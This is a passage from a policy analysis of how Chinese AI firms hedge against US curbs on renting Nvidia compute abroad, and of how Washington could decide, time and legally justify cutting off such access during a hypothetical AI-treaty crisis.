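Dividing capacity also slows training. If ByteDance had three separate clusters of 12,000 B200s instead of one of 36,000, it could lose one and keep the other two. But the run in the earlier example would take three times as long on a single 12,000-chip cluster. Joining the three over long-distance cables would recover some of the speed, but the chips would spend more time waiting for data.

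Spreading compute across countries gives Chinese firms little protection against BIS. According to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, The Information reported before the November rule came out that the rule would require licenses for shipments to seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. The final list has five countries and omits those two. But the separate license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese firms on a large scale applies in every foreign country.

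Some landlords have spread their own risk even less. DayOne, which runs two of the Johor sites, earned 84.3 percent of its revenue from two customers in the first half of 2026, and in October it secured about $3.67 billion in further financing for Johor, 황 reports. A company like this would be in trouble within months if a cut-off stopped its customers from paying rent.

### Reserving capacity before the November rule

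Chinese firms' attempts to reserve overseas chips in November 2026 are the clearest case of hedging against a cut-off. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that firms feared the Huang scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass. One large Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to reserve overseas capacity, and other companies contacted data-center operators about doing so. AsiaOne reported on November 12 that smaller developers were considering the same. The report mentions no signed contract.

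Chinese firms acted late. The House had passed the bill in January, and *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was openly considering limits on remote access by the end of August. If the scandal set off the rush, firms had only eight days before Commerce issued its rule, which was too little time to negotiate a large contract.

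Late reservations were also expensive. Renting a B300, a newer and faster version of the B200, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, up from $4.55 a year earlier. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites these figures from Liquid Compute, an American start-up that tracks rental prices. At the October price, 1,000 of these chips would cost about $68 million a year.

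A reservation may give a firm priority over other customers and a claim for damages if the operator breaks the contract, but it doesn't bind BIS. Rules often exempt existing contracts, and firms may have hoped a new one would too, but BIS gave operators already serving Chinese tenants only 90 days to obtain a license. Any firm that signed in early November therefore bought more of the kind of compute that Washington was about to restrict.

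By late November, operators in Asia were offering American buyers capacity meant for Chinese tenants, according to Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain. The price of a B300 had fallen 7 percent to $7.19. Jain links the fall to the new supply, though he says prices began falling in October, before the rule. His company is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he benefits from attention to these prices, but Nanos and colleagues cite similar reports. Once those chips have new owners or tenants, a Chinese firm could not get them back quickly, even with BIS's permission.

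### Building data centers abroad

A Chinese firm that owns its data center has no cloud contract that a foreign provider could terminate. Chinese internet companies have been building data centers in Southeast Asia for about two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). They probably wanted chips they could not import and sites close to their customers in the region, but owning the data centers also protects them from a cut-off.

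The weakness of running their own sites is that Chinese firms still need someone to supply the accelerators. ByteDance and Alibaba never got the licenses they wanted for 1.12 million H200s at their own sites. At perhaps $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $34 billion. Their choice of the H200 suggests that they hoped for approval because Washington already allowed sales of that chip inside China.

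On November 19, three days after the rule came out, Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the rule would affect products and services in 2027. He suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53 percent in the latest quarter to between 30 and 45 percent, then return to 50 percent or more by 2028. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) adds that Alibaba kept its target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030.

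Alibaba is already spending more than it earns to fund this expansion. Its capital spending rose 60 percent to about $7.5 billion in the September quarter, and the company had a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan, or roughly $5 billion. In August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. It plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032. Fong, in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*, thinks the new controls could slow that plan. If they do, Alibaba could still build more inside China, where it would need its own chips or Huawei's.

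### Training abroad and running models at home

Many Chinese firms train models on Nvidia chips abroad and run them at home on Chinese chips, which are slower but good enough for that work. The Chinese chips are also cheaper for running models and cause "fewer geopolitical headaches", according to The Independent Singapore's *China’s AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025). That phrase suggests worry about American restrictions played some part, but price and the ban on buying better chips would have led firms to the same arrangement.

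If Washington cut off a firm's rented compute overseas, its services in China would keep running and earning money. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said in November that he saw no impact on its cloud business because it mostly runs finished models, Ganglani reports. He said Tencent could run them on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese-made chips. This doesn't help with training, which Tencent expects to take longer.

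Chinese law forbids firms to send sensitive data abroad, so they have to do custom training for many Chinese customers at home, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*. A bank's internal records, for example, could not go to a cluster in Johor. Losing access to foreign cloud compute would therefore not interrupt this work.

Firms have less spare capacity at home than Tencent's remarks suggest. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it wanted the computing power for training, according to Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. A firm that lost its overseas cluster could do what DeepSeek did and move chips from serving users to training, but users would notice the reduced service.

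### Buying permitted Nvidia chips

No foreign operator can cut off a Chinese firm's access to chips in its own data center in China. The H200, the best chip that Chinese firms can buy legally, matches the H100 in peak speed and has more memory. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to allow its sale to China, with the US government collecting 25 percent on each chip.

Chinese firms seem to have received few H200s. Nvidia shipped China $2.4 billion of data-center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s, or 8 percent of the million or so H100 equivalents that Chinese firms rent abroad. Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, CNA reports, and it expects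 no further revenue from data-center chips there.

Some firms bought Nvidia chips early because they expected new restrictions. DeepSeek built up a large stock before the American bans, so it could train in China when others went abroad. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, partly because it feared that Washington would limit supply, according to IBTimes UK. These firms were preparing for a ban on sales, but chips held in China would also help if they lost access to rented compute.

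A stockpile of old chips becomes less useful as models grow. Business Standard reports that, according to Will DePue, DeepSeek and other developers built their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, even the best-stocked developer needed rented or smuggled chips.

Smuggling may have brought in far more chips than licensed sales did. SemiAnalysis says in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Nanos and colleagues support this with trade statistics, in which China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in exports to China. They acknowledge that such mismatches are common and that some of the servers contain no AI chips, so the total is uncertain. Traders began stockpiling restricted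 chips in November because buyers feared a crackdown on smuggling, according to AsiaOne.

### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

Beijing has made it harder for Chinese firms to use Nvidia chips in China. In August 2025 Chinese authorities told companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI processors. Three months later, The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. New data centers that receive state money must use Chinese chips, according to ZDNet Korea.

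Beijing wants orders to go to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers so that they can pay to develop better chips. But each AI developer wants to release its next model before its competitors. Nvidia's chips are faster, and engineers already have software that runs well on them. A developer that switched first would spend months rewriting programs while others kept training.

Renting abroad let firms give their engineers Nvidia chips while complying with Beijing's restrictions on buying them for data centers in China. ByteDance could put Chinese chips in a new data center in Inner Mongolia and still train on Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. The restrictions therefore probably moved some training to places where Washington can interrupt it. A foreign cut-off would do less damage today if regulators had let ByteDance fill its Chinese data centers with all the Nvidia chips it could lawfully buy.

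The November rule brings Chinese firms' interests closer to Beijing's by removing much of their alternative to domestic chips. Martin Lau of Tencent expects all Chinese firms to rely on domestic chips in the long run and thinks the controls will speed up the industry's development. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told The Wall Street Journal that tighter access could make Chinese companies take chip development more seriously, but that progress would "take a while".

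### Moving to Chinese accelerators

A training run inside China on Chinese chips would be safe from all four means of denial, but considerably slower. The next table uses the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, but halves the article's 8-bit speeds for the H200 and B300. Those speeds appear to apply only when the chip can skip half of the arithmetic, which training rarely allows. The V900's memory comes from Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026).

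| Chip | Release | 8-bit operations a second (× 10¹⁵) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 5 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Alibaba Zhenwu V900 | Early 2027 | Not published | 216 GB | Not published |
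| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Huawei's best chip for late 2026 has half the peak speed of Nvidia's H200 from 2023. Huawei's 960DT should match the H200 in early 2027, but the chip it plans for 2029 would still have well under half the speed of Nvidia's newest chip today. These are the companies' own figures, and some of the later ones are provisional.

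Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of its older Ascend 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A super-node connects up to 384 chips so closely that they work almost like one machine. The total may therefore be around 384,000 chips.

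Huawei is also planning systems of 15,488 chips. If they used the Ascend 960DT, two such systems would have the peak speed of about 31,000 H100s, enough in theory to continue the run in the earlier example at one-third speed.

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far short of demand, according to Hindustan Times. If that chip is the 950 series, the year's output would equal about 375,000 H100s, a little over a third of what Chinese firms rent abroad. One of Huawei's largest installations, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American data center. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad.

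Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had shipped more than 560,000 of its Zhenwu chips by May 2026. Its new V900 should go into mass production in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba says the V900 has three times the performance of the previous model and can work in clusters of up to 500,000 chips, but the company has not published an absolute speed. One cluster of that size would need nearly as many chips as T-Head had ever shipped, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032*.

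ByteDance buys most of its Chinese accelerators from Huawei, followed by Cambricon and a smaller maker, Iluvatar CoreX. A source told Reuters that Iluvatar doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026 and gave ByteDance some chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself (The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*).

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been unable to expand production enough on its 7-nanometer process. That process is older than the one used for Nvidia's H100 and fits fewer circuits on the same area of silicon. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the equipment it would need to catch up.

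Some Chinese-designed chips are made in Taiwan or South Korea, and US export controls can cover those. Until November 2026, a foreign factory could in some cases self-certify that a Chinese customer's chip needed no American license. The new rule ended this. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Alibaba has not said who makes the V900. If a foreign company does, Washington may be able to stop the supply.

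**Memory.** An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate production. Since the United States tightened controls on sales to China in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought this memory on the grey market, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere. Huawei says its 950 series uses memory of its own design but has not said who manufactures it.

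The shortage has made Chinese accelerators expensive. By September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the expected price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. At Huawei's price, enough 950DTs to match the computing power of one H100 cost about $75,000. Aolani expected to pay about $30,000 for the same computing power in B200s, including the servers.

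Wu told analysts that T-Head's current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Fong writes that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and expects most of its new processors to be Chinese from 2027. Alibaba has an interest in praising T-Head's products because it is preparing to list the unit on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Wu also said that production would not rise substantially until 2027 or 2028, and that it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen.

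DeepSeek is training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. If V5 is competitive and DeepSeek trained it mostly on Huawei hardware, other developers will know that switching to Huawei chips is possible. Washington would then have less reason to expect that a cut-off could stop a training run.

Chinese firms began this move well before Washington restricted rentals, because of the ban on buying chips and pressure from Beijing. Since November it has also become their main response to losing rented compute.

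### How the hedges compare

The last table rates each hedge by how well it would protect a training run in a treaty crisis. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above. Most of the overseas hedges help against an operator's decision to cut off access but do not protect the supply of American chips. Running models in China rates poorly because it protects a firm's income and customers rather than its training runs, though it would make a cut-off easier to survive.

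| Hedge | Main reason for it | Account suspension | Contract termination | License revocation | Remote disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from third-country operators | Ban on buying chips | Partial: a US company cannot block the account, but the operator can | Partial: local courts may side with the tenant | Weak: the operator needs American chips and licenses | None |
| Spreading over several countries | Unclear, probably the search for chips and power | Partial: other sites may stay open | Partial: other contracts continue | Weak: the November rule applies in all foreign countries | None |
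| Reserving capacity in November 2026 | Fear of a cut-off | None | Partial: the tenant can claim damages | None | None |
| Building data centers abroad | Ban on buying chips, and business abroad | Strong: Chinese managers control access | Strong, unless the firm leases the building | Weak: new chips need a license | Partial: installed chips run for years without support |
| Training abroad, running models at home | Ban on buying chips, and lower cost | None for training | None for training | None for training | None for training |
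| Buying H200s for use in China | Ban on buying better chips | Strong | Strong | Partial: delivered chips keep running, but new deliveries stop | Partial: installed chips run for years without support |
| Moving to Chinese accelerators at home | Ban on buying chips, and Beijing's pressure | Strong | Strong | Strong, unless foreign factories or memory makers supply the parts | Strong |

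## Deciding whether and when to cut off access in a treaty crisis

Before a cut-off, Washington has to decide whether a breach has probably happened, how many tenants to cut off, by what means, how much warning to give, and on what conditions to restore access. It makes sense to take these decisions in order because each limits the next. If officials chose the means first, perhaps because an "is informed" letter was ready, they might stop next month's chip deliveries while the suspected training run continued.

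### The decision step by step

A treaty binds governments, so the breach has to be the Chinese government's. If a developer in Shanghai exceeds the training cap on rented machines in Malaysia, Beijing has broken the treaty only if it promised to control what Chinese companies do abroad. Officials also need to estimate how much computing the run has used. Rental records give an upper limit, and if that limit is below the cap, Washington has time to ask for an inspection.

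The narrowest cut-off covers only the accused developer. A cluster of 36,000 B200s is about 8 percent of the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese firms rent. Cutting off every Chinese tenant would affect about twelve times as much compute, nearly all of it rented by companies that nobody had accused. The broader cut-off would make sense only if Washington believed that Beijing had organized the breach and could move the run from one company's machines to another's.

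Washington could also try to stop large training runs and allow everything else. An operator could do this by disconnecting the fast network between parts of a cluster. If it split 36,000 B200s into separate blocks of 512, the tenant could still fine-tune models and serve customers, but a single block would need about 34 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The tenant might try to link blocks through slower connections, so the operator would have to restrict those too. No operator is publicly known to have done this to a tenant, but operators already control the equipment needed.

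How Washington cuts off access then depends mostly on who runs the machines. An American operator would probably obey a direct order. With a third-country operator, the quickest step is to suspend its BIS license, if it has one. The managers of a Chinese-owned site would refuse an order, so Washington could only apply slower pressure by restricting the site's supply of chips, parts and support.

Warning the tenant before cutting off access would help it less than officials might think. The tenant probably has a recent checkpoint at home, so a surprise suspension would rarely destroy much work. A warning mainly gives it more time at full speed. If its replacement machines are one-third as fast, each extra day on the rented cluster saves it two days later, so a week's notice shortens the delay by about two weeks. A month's notice would also let it prepare the replacement cluster in advance,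 which could save several more weeks. Washington could avoid giving the tenant any warning by informing Beijing at the moment the operator blocks the account.

Officials should write the terms for restoring access before they suspend it. The terms should specify what inspectors need to see, who judges the result, and the date the suspension lapses if inspectors have found no breach. Without an end date, officials who had wrongly suspended access would have to admit their mistake publicly to restore it, and they would be slow to do that.

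Several departments would argue over whether and when to cut off access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that the Commerce Department controlled the decision, VOA reported. Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News. If fear of Beijing's reaction can delay action against one Singaporean supplier for months, a 179-day training run could be half finished before anyone signed an order to cut off access.

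### A real breach and a false alarm

Suppose the treaty caps training runs at 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for a run twice that size. The run takes 179 days at 40 percent utilization and passes the cap around day 90. An informant alerts U.S. officials on day 30. By day 35 the officials have identified the tenant, and inspectors say they need 60 days to reach a finding.

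In the false alarm, the same cluster draws the same electricity, but the developer is doing several smaller runs, each below the cap. Washington can't tell which case it is facing until inspectors have seen the records.

| | Real breach | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend on day 35, before the inspection | The run finishes about 288 days late | The developer loses 60 days, and the operator about $95 million in rent |
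| Wait for the finding on day 95 | The run finishes about 168 days late | Nobody loses access |

The delays are based on the developer keeping a checkpoint and continuing at one-third speed, and they leave out the time to move. Waiting for the inspectors gives a guilty developer 120 days and lets the run pass the cap. By day 95, training has used about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so a checkpoint from that day may already be the kind of model that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and cutting off access can't take it away from the developer.

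How sure Washington should be before acting early depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the breach is real, V the value to the United States of each day's delay to a forbidden run, and L the loss from suspending an innocent tenant. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × 120 × V > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (L + 120V)

Suppose that acting early against a real breach is worth $1.2 billion, and that a mistake costs $300 million in rent, compensation and legal fees. Washington should then act early if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the breach is real. If Beijing's response to a mistake would cost American companies another $10 billion, the threshold rises to about 90 percent. The amounts are invented, and Beijing might retaliate even after a justified cut-off, but the calculation shows that the threshold depends far more on Beijing's reaction than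 on the rent lost on an idle cluster.

Splitting the cluster into small blocks until day 95 would reduce the harm from a mistake. An innocent developer would have to pause its larger runs but could keep its services going. If the breach was real, the split would delay the developer almost as long as a full suspension would.

### How Beijing has retaliated

China has responded to American export controls with limits on its own mineral exports. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets.

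| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Imposes high tariffs on Chinese goods | Requires licenses to export certain rare earths |
| September 30, 2025 | Publishes the Affiliates Rule | |
| October 2025 | | Expands its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspends its October controls for a year |
| Early November 2026 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 |
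| November 16–17, 2026 | Issues the remote-access rule | Threatens countermeasures |
| By November 24, 2026 | | Extends its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to January 27, 2027 |

The Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to listed firms' subsidiaries, and China's response reached far beyond the companies affected. Besides rare earths, it covered some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Goods made outside China could need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Tan notes that China was also responding to heavy American tariffs, so the Affiliates Rule may not have provoked the entire response.

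The Affiliates Rule created little paperwork by comparison. In its Federal Register notice suspending the rule, BIS estimated that companies would submit only 245 fewer license applications over the year. That figure understates the rule's effect, because many suppliers would have dropped a Chinese customer rather than apply. But it suggests that officials cannot predict Beijing's response to a measure from their own estimate of its size.

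China's controls can also do damage quickly. In May 2025, after the April controls, Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets by Tan's count, and American weapons makers also depend on them. The United States could lose several months of car and missile production if China retaliated for a cut-off that delayed one training run by six months.

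Trump and Xi agreed to the suspensions in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes them as an exchange in which the US suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its suspension so that the rule would return automatically in November 2026, then postponed that date by two months in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January 2027 without anyone having to decide to provoke China.

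Beijing's response to the remote-access rule has so far been milder. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against conduct abroad. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That condition left room for talks.

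China's suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on November 27, which made it an early test. Beijing extended the suspension by two months, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, had expected restraint, arguing in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that divisions within the administration had produced the new curbs, so Beijing had good reason to stay close to the president.

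China probably would not show the same restraint in a treaty crisis. In November Xi was about to host Trump and was still negotiating a trade deal. The remote-access rule also gave Chinese tenants 90 days and came without any accusation of a broken promise. A sudden suspension and a public charge of cheating would leave Xi less to protect and make patience look weak. Even without a treaty dispute, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicted that the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal would strain relations further.

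### What international law allows

"Countermeasures" has a narrower meaning in international law than in Beijing's usage, which covers almost any retaliation. A cut-off could count as a suspension of the treaty, as a countermeasure, or as retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. Which one it is depends on what the United States has promised about rentals.

| | Treaty suspension | Countermeasure | Retorsion |
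|---|---|---|---|
| When a cut-off would count as this | The AI treaty guarantees the rentals | Another binding agreement protects them | No agreement protects them |
| Chinese breach required | A material breach of the AI treaty | Any breach of an obligation owed to the United States | None |
| Notice | Normally three months | A demand, notice and an offer to negotiate, with an exception for urgent steps | None |
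| Limit on severity | Washington may suspend only treaty duties | In proportion to the injury | None |
| If China was innocent | The United States has broken the treaty | The United States owes reparation | No legal liability |

**Treaty suspension.** Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it after a material breach by the other. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Exceeding a training cap would surely qualify, but a late report on a small cluster probably would not. China has joined the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though American officials treat many of its rules as binding customary law.

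Article 60 mainly lets Washington suspend its own treaty obligations, such as capping its developers or admitting Chinese inspectors. Washington would need Article 60 for a cut-off only if the treaty promised Chinese firms access to rented chips, for example in return for accepting the cap.

Article 65 requires a party to state its claim in writing and normally wait three months, about half the length of the 179-day run, though it can act sooner in cases of "special urgency". The political process takes even longer. The United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in July 2014 but did not suspend its own obligations until February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

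A government injured by a breach may take **countermeasures**, which means breaking an obligation of its own to make the other government comply. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. These are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. A countermeasure must aim to bring about compliance, not merely punish, and must end once the other side complies. It cannot involve force or violate basic human rights. Article 54 leaves open how far governments other than the injured one may join in, which could matter if Washington asked Japan to help.

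A cut-off would count as a countermeasure if it broke an obligation outside the AI treaty. World Trade Organization rules restrict bans on exporting goods, and China filed a complaint there about American chip controls in December 2022. If China's argument is right, stopping chip deliveries might have to be justified by a Chinese breach, while blocking an account in Johor probably would not. Washington replies that the rules let each country judge its own security interests. VOA reported that China's Foreign Ministry also says the remote-access rule violated understandings between the two countries. A further cut-off might break those understandings too if they were legally binding, but leaders' understandings of this kind usually are not.

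Without such an obligation, cutting off rentals would be **retorsion**, and Washington could do it for any reason or none. This is the most likely classification today, since the United States has never promised China access to foreign data centers. It is also the safest if the suspected breach turns out not to have happened, because a government that took a countermeasure in that case would itself have acted illegally.

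These classifications cover only duties owed to China. An order to a Malaysian company could violate Malaysia's rights. A Chinese breach would not excuse that violation, because a country may take countermeasures only against the government responsible for the breach.

**Timing.** A state that responds before the treaty is broken may be acting too soon, as Hungary did in a dispute the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build dams on the Danube together. Hungary stopped work, and Czechoslovakia built its own scheme to divert the river. Hungary declared the treaty over in May 1992, but the court held that this was premature because Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the water that October. By the same reasoning, a developer that has reserved a huge cluster, or is on day 35 of a run that will pass the treaty's cap on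 day 90, may not yet have put its government in breach. On day 35, Washington could cut off access if doing so broke none of its own obligations (retorsion). It probably could not justify a cutoff that did break them (a countermeasure), unless the treaty also forbade starting such a run.

**Proportionality.** In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must match the injury, given the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. Suspending the accused developer's cluster would easily pass that test, but cutting off every Chinese tenant because one firm had exceeded the treaty's cap would be hard to defend.

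A country taking countermeasures must also, as far as possible, choose ones that let it resume its obligations later. Suspending accounts while preserving the data meets this condition. Ending the lease and renting the chips to another customer does not, at least where the operator could have kept them idle. The law imposes neither condition on retorsion. Washington would still have reason to meet both, because allies will judge a cut-off by similar standards and an innocent tenant will want its machines back.

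### Whether the lever works only once

Tan wrote in May 2026 that an administration could use cloud controls "only once", and that using them too early would give up future leverage for small gains. Tan also feared that early use would push Beijing to replace American technology faster.

In the summer of 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume the H20 chip sales to China that it had stopped in April, but by August Chinese authorities were telling companies not to order the chip. Nvidia had permission to sell again but had lost much of its market, so another threat to withhold the H20 would give Washington far less leverage.

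Other cases suggest, by contrast, that a measure stays useful if the other side still needs what the measure withholds. When BIS lifted its five-week restriction on chip-design software in 2025, the software makers resumed sales to Chinese customers, who had no good substitute. The Affiliates Rule has been in force for only about six weeks, yet Washington has twice traded its suspension for rare earths.

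A cut-off of rented compute probably falls in between. Chinese firms want Nvidia chips badly, and many would rent them again if they could. But after a cut-off they would build more at home and trust foreign operators less. If they rent 1.0 million of the total 4.6 million H100 equivalents that IFP projects for the end of 2026, losing the rentals would add about 3.3 months to a year's work. If half of the rentals later return, and compute from other sources grows to the 6.0 million that IFP projects for the end of 2027, a second cut-off would add only about one month, less than a third of the first delay.

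A narrow cut-off would use up less of this leverage. If Washington suspended one developer for 60 days and restored its access when inspectors cleared it, other tenants would learn that they could get their access back. Expelling every Chinese firm would teach them all to avoid foreign operators. Tan also notes that the legal authority to restrict cloud access could win concessions even if BIS never used it. A threat uses up no leverage while the other side believes it, but it loses its value if Washington bluffs.

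### How much of the lever the November rule has used

Washington began restricting remote access to compute when it had no treaty to enforce. The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models with American chips. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to VOA. Huang had resigned the week before over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. If Doshi is right, officials did not time the rule for bargaining purposes.

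The rule has probably used up most of the leverage Washington would otherwise have had at the end of 2027. IFP expected rentals to grow from 1.0 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents over that year. If the rule stops all of that growth, rented compute will be 64 percent below the forecast even if BIS licenses every existing rental. If BIS licenses only half of them, it will be 82 percent below. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told The Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times republished, that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Evasion will probably keep the real loss below these figures.

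The US Bureau of Industry and Security will decide much of this by February 17, 2027, when operators will need licenses to keep serving existing Chinese tenants. It could still threaten to revoke any licenses it grants.

Washington has also lost the advantage of surprise because of the rule. According to the National Law Review, suppliers must now warn every foreign data center that it will need BIS's permission to take on large Chinese tenants later. Industry insiders told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies are looking into renting in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. Such rentals are risky and rarely large enough to train a new model, but if they spread, Washington will know less about who uses which chips when a treaty crisis begins.

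Washington still has some unused options. The rule does not cover rentals inside the United States or clusters that only recommend videos or products, and the president has not used emergency powers against any Chinese developer's computing. Using these options could still hurt a particular firm, but would add little to a threat against the whole industry.

China has announced no concession on AI in return, but that doesn't make the rule a mistake. If the aim was to slow Chinese training, the rule may do so for years. Saving it as leverage for a crisis would have achieved nothing if the crisis never came.

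### Tenants who expect a cut-off

A threat to cut off access might lead a tenant to speed up its training or move it to its own country, where Washington can neither see nor stop it. Reuters reported that firms rushed to reserve overseas chips in November, which shows that firms react to expected restrictions, though that rush involved contracts rather than training runs already under way.

A developer with a good checkpoint has little reason to move a training run home early. If its home cluster is one-third as fast as the rented one, a day abroad does the work of three at home, so each day it stays saves two days. The only advantage of leaving early is a better-prepared move. If a planned move takes 14 days and a forced one takes 60, planning saves 46 days. The developer should then leave only if the daily chance of a cut-off is above 2 ÷ 46, or about 4 percent, which is roughly the risk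 if it expects a cut-off within the next three weeks. Below that level, it does better to use the rented machines as heavily as possible while preparing a replacement at home.

A tenant worried about a cut-off could also change the order of its work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote access mainly affect pretraining, the large first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Later refinement needs much less compute, so the tenant would do its pretraining abroad first and leave the refinement for home. It might also rent more chips to finish sooner. If the chance of a cut-off were 10 percent each month, a six-month run would have a 53 percent chance of finishing uninterrupted. Doubling the chips would shorten the run to three months and raise that chance to 73 percent.

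Fixed deadlines encourage the same behavior. A training run the size of the example, started on 36,000 B200s on December 1, would be about 44 percent complete by February 17. A tenant that doubted that its operator would get a license would have good reason to use those 78 days.

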